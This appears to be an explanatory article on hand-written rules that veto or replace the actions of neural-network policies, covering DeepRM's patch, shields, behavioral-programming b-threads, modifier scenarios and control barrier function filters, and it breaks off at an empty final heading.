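# Human-written rules that block the actions of learned policies

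## A learned policy and the rules placed around it

Many systems that run on a neural network also contain hand-written rules. At each step the network proposes an action, and the rules can forbid or replace it before the system carries it out. DeepRM, a job scheduler for computer clusters, is a small example. Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained its network to allocate processors and memory to jobs waiting in a queue. At each step the network either starts one of those jobs or passes, starting nothing new while the running jobs continue. In simulation it did as well as standard hand-made schedulers or better, across a wide range of loads. But it sometimes picked an empty slot in the queue, assigning resources to a job that did not exist. Katz (2020), in *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling*, recounts that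 Mao and colleagues handled this with a hand-written patch that changes the network's choice to "pass" whenever it picks a nonexistent job.

The patch changes none of the network's 89,451 parameters. The network still tends to pick empty slots, but the patch keeps those choices from reaching the cluster.

### From a state to an action

A *state* is the description of the situation that the network receives as input. In DeepRM it is a set of grids and a count. Some grids show which units of each resource the running jobs will occupy over the next 20 time steps, and others show what each of the first ten waiting jobs needs. The count is the number of jobs waiting behind those ten. An *action* is one of the options available at that moment. DeepRM can start any one of the ten waiting jobs or pass, which makes eleven actions.

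A *policy* maps states to actions. Mao and colleagues define it as a set of probabilities, where π(s, a) is the probability of taking action a in state s. By their count, DeepRM has up to 2^100 state-action pairs, too many to store in a table, so it uses a neural network instead, on the reasoning that similar states call for similar actions.

The last layer of such a network produces one number for each action, its *score*. Scores can be any size and can be negative, so a function called *softmax* turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

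π(s, a) = exp(score of a) / sum of exp(score of b) over all actions b

Three actions with scores 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program then either draws an action at random according to these probabilities or takes the one with the highest score. Drawing at random is useful in training because the network has to try an action before it can learn its results.

### What training leaves behind

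In reinforcement learning, the environment returns a number, called the reward, after each step, and the training program adjusts the network to increase the total reward over time. DeepRM's reward at each step is minus the sum of 1/T over every job in the system, where T is the time the job would ideally take. A job that spends C steps in the system therefore contributes −C/T in total. C/T is the job's slowdown, so maximizing the total reward minimizes the sum of the slowdowns.

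Mao and colleagues used 100 sample sequences of arriving jobs and ran each one 20 times per training round. For every action in a run, the program compared the reward v that followed with the average b at the same time step over the 20 runs. It then moved the network's parameters θ by a small step η:

θ ← θ + η · ∇ log π(s, a) · (v − b)

The gradient ∇ log π(s, a) is the direction to move the parameters to make action a more likely in state s. Training makes actions that turned out better than average more likely and worse ones less likely. The network learns little beyond what the reward measures. When Mao and colleagues trained DeepRM to reduce slowdown, slowdown averaged 2.81 and completion time averaged 17.55 steps. When they trained it to reduce completion time, slowdown averaged 4.16 and completion time averaged 15.08 steps.

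The reward may also explain the phantom jobs. In the simulated cluster, an invalid choice had the same effect as passing, which was to advance the clock one step. If an empty slot counted as invalid, which seems likely, then picking one brought the same reward as passing, so training did not discourage it.

*Imitation learning* trains the network on an expert's recorded demonstrations, without a reward. The training program adjusts the network until it gives a high probability to the action the expert took in each recorded state.

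Either way, the network ends up fitted to a *training distribution*, meaning the states and actions it met in training and how often it met them. DeepRM's is easy to describe because Mao and colleagues generated the jobs it trained on. Four jobs in five lasted between 1 and 3 time steps and the rest between 10 and 15. Each job used between a quarter and a half of the cluster's supply of one of two resources and at most a tenth of the other. They tested the network on new job sequences generated the same way, so the results may not hold for a cluster full of 40-step jobs. *Categorizing methods for integrating machine learning with executable specifications* (Harel, Yerushalmi and colleagues, 2023) describes errors on cases the system has not met before as a known weakness of deep learning. A large training set does not remove this weakness. *Enhancing Deep Learning with Scenario-Based Override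 Rules* (Ashrov and Katz, 2023) cites networks that misread stop signs after training on millions of street images.

The distribution of states a policy encounters also depends on its own actions, since each action affects which state comes next. A rule that changes the action changes the next state too, and the network may have rarely or never reached that state in training.

### Two places for a rule

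The program reads the state, runs the network to get the scores, selects an action and carries it out. The environment then moves to a new state, and the program repeats these steps.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places in this loop for a safeguard. The paper's safeguard is a shield, a module that a program computes from a safety specification and a model of the environment, but a hand-written rule can go in either place too.

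A rule applied *before the choice* determines which actions are permitted in the current state, and the system selects only among those. With softmax, the programmer can do this by setting the score of every forbidden action to minus infinity, which makes its probability exactly zero. If a rule forbids the first of the three actions in the example above, the probabilities of the other two rise from 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.73 and 0.27. Their ratio stays the same, so the network's ranking of the remaining actions does not change. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that several widely used training algorithms already have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. Where no such version exists, this kind of rule can be hard to build in.

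A rule applied *after the choice* corrects it. The network selects from the full list, and if the rule forbids the selection, the program substitutes something else. DeepRM's patch works this way. Such a rule is easy to add because it only overwrites an output, but someone has to decide what the substitute will be. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two problems. The substitute may be safe but poor for the task, and a rule that intervenes only at the last moment can leave the system oscillating at the edge of the safe region.

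When an action is a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle, the usual correction is the smallest change that makes it safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a function that takes the state and the desired action and returns the safe action closest to the desired one.

When the list of actions is finite, removing forbidden actions before the system chooses can give the same behavior as replacing a forbidden choice afterwards. The two methods match if the system always takes the highest-scoring action and the replacement is the highest-scoring permitted action. They can differ when the replacement is a fixed action such as "pass".

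### Veto, forcing and penalty

A rule can *veto* an action and leave the rest open, or *force* an action by making it the only one available. Katz forces an action with a rule that blocks all the others.

In DeepRM, the way a safeguard handles an invalid action can determine whether the cluster starts a job. Katz wrote his own version of the safeguard for a queue of five slots. It blocks the action for each empty slot and never blocks "pass", so at least one action always remains. If only slots 2 and 4 hold jobs, and the network scores slot 1 highest and slot 2 second, the original patch forces a pass and the cluster starts nothing new in that step. Katz's veto blocks slots 1, 3 and 5, so the system starts the job in slot 2. Both versions prevent the phantom job, but the veto keeps more of what the network learned.

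A *penalty* is a negative reward for doing something the designer dislikes. It changes the network's parameters during training, through the same update as any other reward, but doesn't block any actions at run time. Könighofer and colleagues note that even a policy that has finished exploring and acts on the best of its knowledge is not guaranteed to avoid every unsafe action.

A policy trained with penalties can still take dangerous actions. Suppose penalties have pushed a dangerous action's score 5 points below that of the only alternative. Softmax still gives the dangerous action a probability of about 0.7 percent, so a system that samples its actions will take it about seven times in every thousand such states. A system that always takes the highest-scoring action avoids this only if the scores are in the right order, which they may not be in a state unlike any in training. A larger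 penalty can widen the gap in states the network has met, but the designer has to guess the size. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) reports trials with penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000.

Many systems use both penalties and vetoes. But a veto covers only what somebody thought to write down. Harel and colleagues note that override rules can enforce behavior for a certain input without guaranteeing correct behavior on all other inputs.

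### The override rule as a triple

Katz defines a general form for hand-written patches, the *override rule*. It is a triple ⟨P, Q, α⟩, where P is a condition on the network's input, Q a condition on its output, and α an action. If P and Q both hold when the program evaluates the network, the system takes α, whatever the network selected.

His worked example is a network small enough to draw on a page. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, three hidden units, and two outputs, y1 and y2, which are the scores of two possible actions. The action with the higher score wins. For the input (1, 0) the network computes y1 = 1 and y2 = 0, so it selects y1. For (0, 1) it computes y1 = 0 and y2 = 3 and selects y2. Now add the rule

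⟨x1 > 0 and x2 < x1, true, y2⟩

The input (1, 0) meets the first condition, since 1 is greater than 0 and 0 is less than 1. The second condition is "true", so it holds for any output. Both conditions hold, so the rule changes the system's action from y1 to y2. The input (0, 1) fails the first condition because x1 is 0, so the system takes the action the network selected.

Replacing "true" with y2 > 10 would make the rule depend on the output as well. It would then do nothing for the input (1, 0), where y2 is 0, and the system would go back to selecting y1. (Ashrov and Katz repeat the definition with a different small network, in which the rule changes y2 to y1, so the two papers' examples are easy to mix up.)

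DeepRM's patch fits the same form, with one triple for each slot i. P is "slot i is empty", Q is "slot i has the highest score", and α is "pass".

The triple has no memory, however. Its condition depends only on the network's current input and output, so it cannot express a rule such as "after the same action three times in a row, choose a different one" unless the input includes past actions.

### Where the idea comes from

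People used rules to block programs' actions before they applied them to neural networks. In computer security, *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyzes monitors that watch a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to break a policy, for instance by sending a message after it has read a file. Termination is a reasonable response for a program that might leak data, but a bad one for a program flying an aircraft, because the aircraft still needs to be controlled.

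Control engineers instead kept a second, simpler controller ready. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the approach with sorting programs. A fast program that nobody has verified runs first, a checker tests whether its output is sorted, and a slow but verified program takes over if the output is wrong or late. The Boeing 777 similarly pairs a sophisticated flight controller with one based on the older 747's control laws. The complex component can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn in May 2016 and went into a dive. An automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Engineers now use the same arrangement for learned driving controllers, and *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous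 Driving* (2026) extends the check beyond collisions to whether the vehicle can still complete its mission after a command.

In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) presented a method for building a guard, or shield, automatically from a few properties, such as that two crossing roads must never both have a green light. The shield corrects a wrong output in the same time step and otherwise does not interfere with the system. Alshiekh and colleagues applied this approach to reinforcement learning two years later. But Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that people often find the decisions of a computed shield about as hard to interpret as those of the learned policy.

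Hand-written rules are easier to read individually, and they were added to neural systems more informally, as patches. Katz found them in DeepRM and in Pensieve, which picks the quality of streamed video. In DeepRM they were unrestricted Python code inside the module that calls the network. He worried about such patches accumulating, because it may be unclear which of two applicable rules prevails, or whether the order of checking matters. He proposed writing each rule as a module in behavioral programming, which builds a system from independent pieces that request, wait for and block events.

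## How independently written rules are combined at run time

When patches are ordinary code, the program runs them one after another, and the result can depend on the order. Suppose the five-slot version of DeepRM's queue has jobs only in slots 2 and 4, and nothing is running on the cluster. DeepRM's own patch changes the choice of an empty slot to "pass". To keep machines from sitting idle, another programmer adds a patch that changes "pass" to the network's highest-scoring slot if jobs are waiting and the cluster is idle. The network picks slot 1, which is empty. If the older patch runs first, it changes slot 1 to "pass", and the newer one changes "pass" back to slot 1, so the final choice is still an empty slot. If the newer patch runs first, there is no "pass" for it to change. The older one then changes slot 1 to "pass", and the cluster stays idle.

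Besides the unclear order, Katz objected that conditions in loose patches can hide part of the system's logic where other developers do not expect it.

In behavioral programming, each module declares which events it requests and which it forbids. A shared engine combines all the declarations before any event happens, so a blocking rule never changes a choice already made. Harel, Marron and Weiss introduced the approach in 2010, according to Bar-Sinai, Weiss and Shmuel (2018). It grew out of live sequence charts, a visual language for stating what a system must do, may do and must not do.

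*Behavioral Programming* (Harel, Marron and Weiss, 2012) illustrates how independently written rules can be combined with a tic-tac-toe program made of modules called *b-threads*, short for behavior threads. One b-thread makes the players take turns. Another waits until someone marks a square and then blocks any further mark there. A third waits for X to mark two squares in a line and then requests an O in the remaining square. If the program turns out to be weak against an X player who takes two opposite corners around an O in the center, the programmer can add a b-thread that waits for that sequence and requests an O on an edge, without changing the others.

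### One synchronization step

A b-thread runs like any small program until it reaches a *synchronization point*, where it pauses and declares three sets of events. It *requests* the events it proposes, *waits for* events it does not propose but must react to, and *blocks* events that must not happen at this point. An event is a name for something that can happen, such as opening a tap slightly, and it can carry data.

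When all the b-threads have paused, the engine works out the *enabled set*, which contains the events that at least one b-thread requests and none blocks. Ashrov and Katz write it as the union of all requests minus the union of all blocks:

E(q) = [R₁(q₁) ∪ … ∪ Rₙ(qₙ)] \ [B₁(q₁) ∪ … ∪ Bₙ(qₙ)]

Here qᵢ is the current state of b-thread i, Rᵢ(qᵢ) is the set of events it requests in that state, and Bᵢ(qᵢ) is the set of events it blocks. The combined state of all the b-threads is q.

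The engine triggers one event from the enabled set. Every b-thread that requested or waited for that event resumes and runs to its next synchronization point. The others stay where they are, and their declarations carry over to the next step. If the enabled set is empty, the program halts or waits for an external event, such as a sensor reading.

An event is enabled if at least one b-thread requests it and none blocks it. Waiting for an event does not affect whether it is enabled. Requests and blocks are each combined across b-threads by union, so the order in which the programmer wrote or listed the b-threads does not affect which events are enabled.

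The formula doesn't determine which enabled event the engine picks. Harel and colleagues mention several methods, including a random choice, a fixed priority order, looking ahead and learning from experience. Their Java version gives each b-thread its own priority and takes the first request, in priority order, that no b-thread blocks, so a run always comes out the same way. Priorities reintroduce an order among the b-threads, but it affects only the choice among events that none of them blocks.

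The engine has to wait for every b-thread to reach its synchronization point, so one that never does freezes the whole program. For large systems, Harel and colleagues expect programmers to divide the b-threads into groups that synchronize internally and communicate with other groups only through events.

### Hot and cold water

The standard example is a program that controls a hot tap and a cold tap whose water mixes. It starts with two b-threads. AddHotThreeTimes requests the event addHot three times and then stops, and AddColdThreeTimes does the same with addCold. Neither blocks anything, so the three addHots and three addColds can come in any of 20 orders. In the Java version the hot b-thread has the higher priority, which gives this log:

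addHot, addHot, addHot, addCold, addCold, addCold

The program does not fix the order of actions because no requirement specifies it. *Context-Oriented Behavioral Programming* (2020) contrasts this with languages such as Java and C, in which the programmer must specify exactly when each action happens.

Now suppose the temperature has to stay steady. The programmer adds a third b-thread, Interleave, which waits for addHot while blocking addCold, then waits for addCold while blocking addHot, and repeats.

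| Step | Requested | Blocked | Enabled and triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | addHot, addCold | addCold | addHot |
| 2 | addHot, addCold | addHot | addCold |
| 3 | addHot, addCold | addCold | addHot |
| 4 | addHot, addCold | addHot | addCold |
| 5 | addHot, addCold | addCold | addHot |
| 6 | addCold | addHot | addCold |

Only one of the 20 orders is left. The code of the first two b-threads is unchanged. In step 2, AddHotThreeTimes is already requesting its second addHot, and the request stays pending until Interleave stops blocking it.

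### The network as one b-thread

Katz represents a neural network in such a program as a separate b-thread called O_DNN. It waits for an input event, which signals that the network has a new state to evaluate. Then it requests every possible output event at once, and after one of them occurs it goes back to waiting. The other b-threads therefore treat any output as possible. When the program runs, the engine evaluates the real network and triggers its highest-scoring output, or the next-highest if some b-thread blocks that one.

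A separate b-thread, the sensor, requests the input events. Rules may wait for inputs but may not block them. Only O_DNN may request outputs, while rules may wait for them or block them. (In their review of ways to combine learning with executable specifications, Harel and colleagues describe a looser arrangement, in which other b-threads may request additional events as well.)

The b-thread that implements Katz's veto on empty slots in DeepRM has two synchronization points. At the first, it waits for an input event, which carries a yes-or-no value for each of the five slots. It then collects the output events that belong to empty slots. At the second, it blocks those events and waits for any output event. When one occurs, the b-thread resumes, the block ends, and the loop starts again.

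The two patches that interfered with each other can become two b-threads, one that blocks the empty slots 1, 3 and 5, and another that blocks "pass" when jobs are waiting and the cluster is idle. Slots 2 and 4 stay enabled whichever rule the programmer lists first, and the network's scores determine which of the two jobs starts.

If only slot 4 held a job, the same two b-threads would leave a single enabled event, and the system would have to select it even though neither rule mentions slot 4. A programmer can also force an action deliberately, as Katz does with the override rule from his two-output example. The b-thread reads x1 and x2 from the input event and, if they meet the rule's condition, blocks y1, leaving only y2.

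### Rules that remember

A b-thread keeps its state between steps, so it can act on what happened earlier. One of Katz's rules blocks y2 once after the network has chosen it three times in a row. The b-thread for this rule has one state for each number of consecutive y2 choices so far, and it blocks y2 only in the last state. The triple ⟨P, Q, α⟩ cannot express this rule because it has no memory.

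Katz wrote a longer version for Custard, a neural network that sets how fast a sender transmits data over a computer network. Custard could settle on a rate below what the connection can carry and stay there. If the inputs and outputs stay the same for ten rounds, the b-thread blocks that output in the next round. This forces Custard to change its rate, but not necessarily to a higher one.

The remembered sequence can also come from a specific failure. *Non-Intrusive Repair of Safety and Liveness Violations in Reactive Programs* (Harel, Katz and colleagues, 2014) starts from a run in which the program breaks a safety requirement. Its tool leaves the existing code unchanged and generates a new b-thread that waits for the events of that run in order and blocks the last one that the program itself requested. Another pending request may then go ahead.

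### Why a new block cannot undo an old one

Adding a b-thread that waits and blocks but never requests anything leaves the union of requests unchanged and cannot shrink the union of blocks. So in any given combination of states, every event enabled with the new b-thread was already enabled without it.

Over a whole run, too, a b-thread that only blocks events can remove behaviors but cannot add any. The existing b-threads respond only to events, so after the same sequence of events they are in the same states, with the same requests and blocks, whether or not the new b-thread is present. The old program could therefore have produced any sequence that the enlarged program can produce, event by event.

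Blocking can remove many possible behaviors. *From Stories to Bugs* (Weiss, Elyasaf and Weiss, 2026) gives an example in which one b-thread requests three presses of a green button and another requests ten presses of a red one. The thirteen presses can come in 286 orders. Adding a b-thread that blocks a green press directly after another green press reduces this to 165.

This is useful for safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Harel, Katz and colleagues define a safety property as one where every violating run has a *bad prefix*, a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the property. If the old b-threads could never produce a bad prefix, the enlarged program cannot produce one either. A programmer can therefore add a veto to a program with fifty others without checking whether it breaks the safety properties those vetoes already enforce.

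The argument depends on b-threads communicating only through events. If a new b-thread overwrites a variable that an old one reads, the old one may behave differently. The argument also fails if the new b-thread makes requests of its own. Ashrov and Katz give an example with TurtleBot, a wheeled robot that must navigate to a target. A b-thread called MoveForward requests a forward move when the path ahead is clear. If TurnLeft is added, it blocks the forward move when the space to the left is clear and requests a left turn instead. The program can then make left turns that it could not make before.

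The guarantee also covers only what the b-threads enforce, and some behavior that seems safe depends on the network's preferences. Harel, Katz and colleagues note that the same b-threads can satisfy a requirement under one method of choosing events and violate it under another. Suppose a robot stands with a staircase on its right. No rule forbids turning right, but the network has always scored "left" higher. A new rule then blocks "left" for an unrelated reason. If "right" has the next-highest score, the robot turns right and goes down the stairs. The old program also allowed that turn, so the new rule adds no new behavior, but it causes the robot to choose a dangerous one.

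### Why liveness is different

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Adding a rule that blocks actions can violate this property by removing every way for the good event to happen.

Blocking rules can stop a program early even when there are only two taps. *Exploring and Evaluating Interplays of BPpy with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yaacov, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the water program written in BPpy, a Python library for behavioral programming. Its blocking b-thread is looser than Interleave and only forbids two HOT events in a row. Suppose the engine triggers COLD three times and then HOT. The b-thread now blocks HOT until another event occurs, but no COLD requests are left, so the program stops after one portion of hot water instead of three. Of the eight runs this program allows, four deliver all six portions and four get stuck like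 this. Without the rule, every run delivers all six.

A program can also fail to reach its goal while it keeps running. *Keeping Behavioral Programs Alive* (Yaacov, Elyasaf and Weiss, 2024) describes a railway crossing where separate b-threads request the arrival of trains. Passenger trains may come at any time, while freight and maintenance trains must each come at least three times, so their b-threads make three requests each. Later the operator requires a maintenance train between any two freight trains. A new b-thread waits for a freight train and then blocks the next one until a maintenance train has come.

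The order F M M F M F, where F is freight and M is maintenance, satisfies every requirement. But the engine may also choose M M M F. The maintenance b-thread has then made all its requests, so nothing can lift the block on freight. Passenger trains keep arriving forever, and a second freight train never arrives.

Yaacov, Elyasaf and Weiss trace the fault to the older freight b-thread. It requests three trains, but the standard rules of behavioral programming don't require the engine to grant a request. The researchers add a flag called *must-finish*, which marks states where a b-thread still has something to finish. A run counts as live if, from every point in the run, each b-thread later reaches a state without the flag. A block-only b-thread can still remove the live runs, and the engine has to consider future steps to stay on a live run.

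Blocking can help with some liveness requirements. Katz's rule against repeating an output makes the network switch to a different output after a fixed number of steps. He also mentions a rule that blocks the output with a small probability each time. In a system that runs indefinitely, the block eventually occurs with probability 1.

### Reacting to the choice itself

A b-thread declares its blocks before the engine picks an event, and it receives the engine's choice only when it resumes. Ashrov and Katz found this limiting when they added rules to two existing systems. One was Aurora, a neural network that, like Custard, sets sending rates. They wanted a polite mode in which Aurora gives way to other traffic, for example by halving its rate. If the network is about to choose rate x, a b-thread would have to block every rate except x/2 before receiving x.

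The other system was a TurtleBot whose network gives each move a probability, and the program then draws a move at random. Ashrov and Katz wanted to reject a drawn move if its probability was too low. The rule had to examine the move before the robot made it, which an ordinary b-thread cannot do. In this respect, ordinary b-threads are weaker than the triple ⟨P, Q, α⟩, whose condition Q can refer to the network's current output.

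The first solution was to let the network's event happen but stop treating it as final. In Aurora, O_DNN requests an event, UpdateSendingRate, that carries the rate x. A new b-thread, ReduceThroughput, waits for this event, lowers the rate if polite mode is on, and requests a second event, UpdateSendingRateReduce, with the result. The b-threads that used to wait for the first event now wait for the second, which is a *proxy event* that stands in for the original.

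For TurtleBot, the b-thread waits for the drawn move and compares its probability with the threshold. If the probability is too low, the b-thread sends the same input to the network again, which leads to another random draw. Once a drawn move's probability is high enough, the b-thread requests a proxy event that carries the move.

Ashrov and Katz were not satisfied with proxy events. To introduce one, the programmer has to rename events in existing b-threads, although the approach is meant to allow additions without such edits. Every output must then pass through the new rule, even when no correction is needed, and the system cannot work without that rule.

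Adding a rule can require changes to existing ones. Aurora needed another b-thread to raise the rate again once other traffic had subsided. If the new b-thread had used the same proxy event as the first, the two rules could have requested contradictory rates in the same step. Ashrov and Katz gave it its own proxy event and made it block the first one, so that restoring the rate took priority over reducing it. They then had to change the b-threads that waited for the first proxy event so that they also waited for the new one.

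They proposed a new kind of module in 2023, the *modifier scenario*. It has states and reacts to events like a b-thread, but in place of requests and blocks it has a function f. At each synchronization point the engine collects all the requests R and all the blocks B. If at least one event is enabled, it triggers

e = f(q, R, B)

where q is the current state. The function can read the rate that the network requests and return half of it in the same step. By convention f may not return an event that some b-thread blocks, but it may return one that nobody requested. The override rule changes accordingly, from ⟨P, Q, α⟩ to ⟨P, Q, f⟩, where f turns the network's output into another output instead of always substituting the same action α.

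With this extension, Ashrov and Katz replaced Aurora's two override b-threads with one, reduced the TurtleBot rule to a single synchronization point, and removed the proxy events from both designs. The extension was not yet part of the existing software packages, but they planned to add it.

A modifier weakens the guarantee of pure blocking because it can add behaviors by triggering events that no b-thread requested. It must respect every block, so it can't trigger a bad event that a b-thread blocks. But if the bad event was absent only because no b-thread requested it, a modifier can introduce it.

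With several modifiers, order can matter again. Ashrov and Katz assume a single modifier for simplicity, although they say a collection of modifiers could implement it. Suppose one function halves the sending rate and another raises any rate below 10 to 10. If the network outputs 12, halving first gives 6, which the second function raises to 10. Applying the minimum first leaves the rate at 12, and halving then gives 6. The programmer has to choose an order, as with the two DeepRM patches.

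### Blocking a range of numbers

The formula for the enabled set works well with a short list of events, such as eleven scheduling actions, but a sending rate or a steering angle can take too many values to list. An extension of behavioral programming treats an event as a variable, and b-threads state conditions on its value. In Katz's example, one b-thread requests e ≥ 5 and another blocks e ≥ 7, where e is a whole number. The engine passes these conditions to a *constraint solver*, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical formulas. The solver may return e = 6.

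The logic is the same as before. The solver looks for a value that at least one b-thread requests and none blocks, so with Rᵢ and Bᵢ now standing for conditions it has to satisfy

(R₁ or … or Rₙ) and not (B₁ or … or Bₙ)

A b-thread can forbid a whole range of values with one condition, regardless of which other conditions are in force. Harel and colleagues describe a simulated football player built this way. Different b-threads restrict the angle of its kick, and the solver finds an angle that complies with all of them.

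Yaacov, Weiss and colleagues measured how much time and memory this takes in BPpy, using a solver called Z3. They wrote three programs twice, once with the solver and once with a separate event for every possible value. One program is a game with N buckets in a circle, each holding up to B units of water. A stepmother pours in A units per turn, trying to fill a bucket, and Cinderella then empties C neighboring buckets. A single b-thread blocks every outcome in which some bucket holds more than B units. The version without the solver needs a separate event for each combination of water levels, which means 11⁵, or 161,051, events for five buckets of ten units. As B grew, this version's time and memory use rose rapidly, while the solver version's stayed constant.

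The second program flips whole rows or columns in a grid of zeros and ones, with one row or column blocked at each move. Running time grew exponentially with the size of the grid in both versions, but much more slowly in the solver version. The third program searches for a point inside a circle but outside a regular polygon drawn in it. Both versions became much slower as the polygon gained edges, which leaves less room between the two shapes. The version with separate events was at least as fast as the solver version up to 164 edges, but beyond that its running time rose sharply. The solver version used less memory than the version with separate events, though more than it used in the other two problems.

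On this evidence, solvers scale better than lists of events, but their running time depends heavily on the kind of constraint. The polygon problem, with many equations over real numbers, probably resembles steering or flying more than the bucket game does. None of the three programs used a neural network to choose the values. A controller that must act many times a second also needs a limit on how long its slowest step can take, which a trend in running time does not provide.

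A solver also needs a range of requested values to search. When there is a finite list of actions, O_DNN requests all of them, so others remain if a rule blocks the best one. In Aurora, O_DNN requests only the rate that the network computed. If that rate is 12 and a rule blocks everything above 10, no value satisfies both the request and the rule. A b-thread could request a range instead, but the solver may return any permitted value in it, including one far from 12.

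## What runs in place of a blocked action

When a rule blocks an action, the system still has to do something in that step. If it sends no new command, a moving robot may keep rolling.

Suppose a wheeled robot's policy assigns a probability of 0.60 to forward, 0.25 to left and 0.15 to right, and a rule blocks forward because an obstacle is ahead. The programmer chooses what the robot does instead, separately from the rule.

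### Choosing from a short list

Katz's engine takes the highest-scoring action that no rule blocks, so the robot in the example turns left every time.

A system that draws its actions at random can redraw from the permitted ones, which keeps their probabilities in the same ratio. If left has probability 0.25 and right has 0.15, dividing each by their sum of 0.40 gives 0.625 for left and 0.375 for right. The program can compute these probabilities directly or keep drawing from the original ones until a permitted action comes up. Redrawing can also keep a robot from getting stuck. If turning left leads the robot around a pillar and back to the same spot, a robot that always takes the next-ranked action will circle forever, while one that redraws will eventually turn right.

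Other methods choose the replacement without using the network's action probabilities. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes two common ways to replace an unsafe action: drawing one of the safe actions with equal probability, or switching to a failsafe controller. The simplest failsafe is a fixed default, such as stopping. The last two methods in the table replace an action only when the policy draws "forward", which happens 60 percent of the time.

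| Method | Left | Right | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the highest-ranked permitted action | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Redraw from the permitted actions | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Replace a blocked draw with left or right, equally likely | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Replace a blocked draw with "stop" | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

In the method of Alshiekh and colleagues, the policy passes the shield a ranked list of one or more actions, and the shield picks the first safe one. If none is safe, the shield substitutes a default safe action from outside the list, which they describe as "arbitrary but fixed". With a one-entry list, the robot might therefore turn right whenever its action is blocked, because of how the code orders the actions. An advantage of the method is that it works with a finished policy that has no information about the shield.

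A default has to be safe in every state where the program might use it. "Pass" meets this condition in DeepRM, but stopping is a bad default for a robot crossing a railway line. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) treats safe stopping as a form of recovery, which has to bring the system into a safe state and not merely suppress the current action. A default can also prevent the system from finishing its task. A robot that stops in front of a stationary obstacle will probably receive much the same input at the next step, so a policy that always takes its top-ranked action will propose moving forward again, and the robot will stay where it is.

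### The nearest permitted action

The usual substitute for a blocked speed or steering angle is the closest permitted value. The *control barrier function* filter is a widely used way to find it. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) applied this filter to adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

The designer first writes a function h of the state x that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter then limits how fast h may fall:

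dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition allows h to fall quickly far from danger, where h is large, but not at all at the edge of the safe region, where h is zero. A system that starts in a safe state stays in safe states if every action meets this condition.

The filter finds the action u that satisfies the condition and is closest to the proposed action:

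minimize (u − u_proposed)² subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

Engineers usually apply this method to systems in which dh/dt is a linear function of the action plus a constant. The problem is then a *quadratic program*, which computers can solve quickly enough to do so at every control step.

Take a robot at position 8 on a line, with an obstacle at position 10. The action is its velocity u, and h = 10 − x is the remaining distance. The designer chooses α(h) = 0.5h, which limits the velocity to half the remaining distance:

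h = 10 − 8 = 2

dh/dt = −u

−u + 0.5 × 2 ≥ 0, so u ≤ 1

If the policy proposes a speed of 3, the nearest permitted speed is 1. A proposed speed of 0.8 would pass unchanged, as would any speed away from the obstacle. At position 9 the limit drops to 0.5. If the policy keeps proposing 3, the robot gets ever closer to the obstacle without touching it. The remaining distance after t seconds is 2e^(−t/2), or about 0.74 after two seconds and 0.27 after four.

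The choice of α determines how early the filter acts. With α(h) = 2h, the limit at position 8 would be 4, so the filter would allow the proposed speed of 3. The calculation assumes the filter updates the speed continuously. If the robot held each command for two seconds, a speed of 1 would take it from position 8 to the obstacle.

In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) apply the same filter to the output of networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. They approximate the arm and the obstacles as ellipsoids and compute h from the separation between them.

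Finding a valid h is often difficult. The robot on the line can change its velocity instantly, but real machines can't. A robot that is moving at speed 3 and can slow down by at most 1 unit per second each second needs 4.5 units to stop. At position 8 it can no longer avoid a collision, although h is still 2. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, warn that a purely geometric condition like this one does not guarantee that some available action can prevent a later violation. A valid h for this robot would have to depend on its speed as well as its position.

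The nearest safe action can also leave the robot stuck. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, studied a controller that handles safety and progress toward the goal in one quadratic program. The program must satisfy the safety condition but may relax the progress condition, which requires reducing a function V that is zero at the goal.

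In the example, the goal is at (0, 0), and a circular obstacle of radius 1.5 is centered at (0, 3). The function V = 3x₁² + 0.5x₂² weights squared error along x₁ six times as heavily as squared error along x₂. A robot that starts at (4, 4), well away from the obstacle, stops against the side of the obstacle farthest from the goal and never reaches the goal.

The resting point is (0, 4.5), where V is about 10.1. To get around the obstacle, the robot would first have to move sideways along its edge, but this raises V to about 10.3 at x₁ = 0.3, so it counts as moving away from the goal. If the robot is pushed slightly, the controller brings it back. Reis and colleagues avoid this by letting the controller rotate V around the goal as the robot approaches the obstacle. They prove that, under their assumptions, no resting points then remain on the obstacle's edge.

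Krasowski and colleagues found other problems when they implemented nearest-action filters. Small numerical errors sometimes left the optimization without a solution, so the filter needed a fallback anyway. The nearest safe action also tends to lie at the limit of what is safe, which leaves fewer safe actions at the next step. After a few unsafe proposals in a row, very few safe actions remained. They suggest aiming for a point some margin inside the limit. Their survey also cites Fisac and colleagues, who argue that in uncertain real environments, the action leading farthest from danger performs better than the one nearest the proposal.

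### Keeping a fallback within reach

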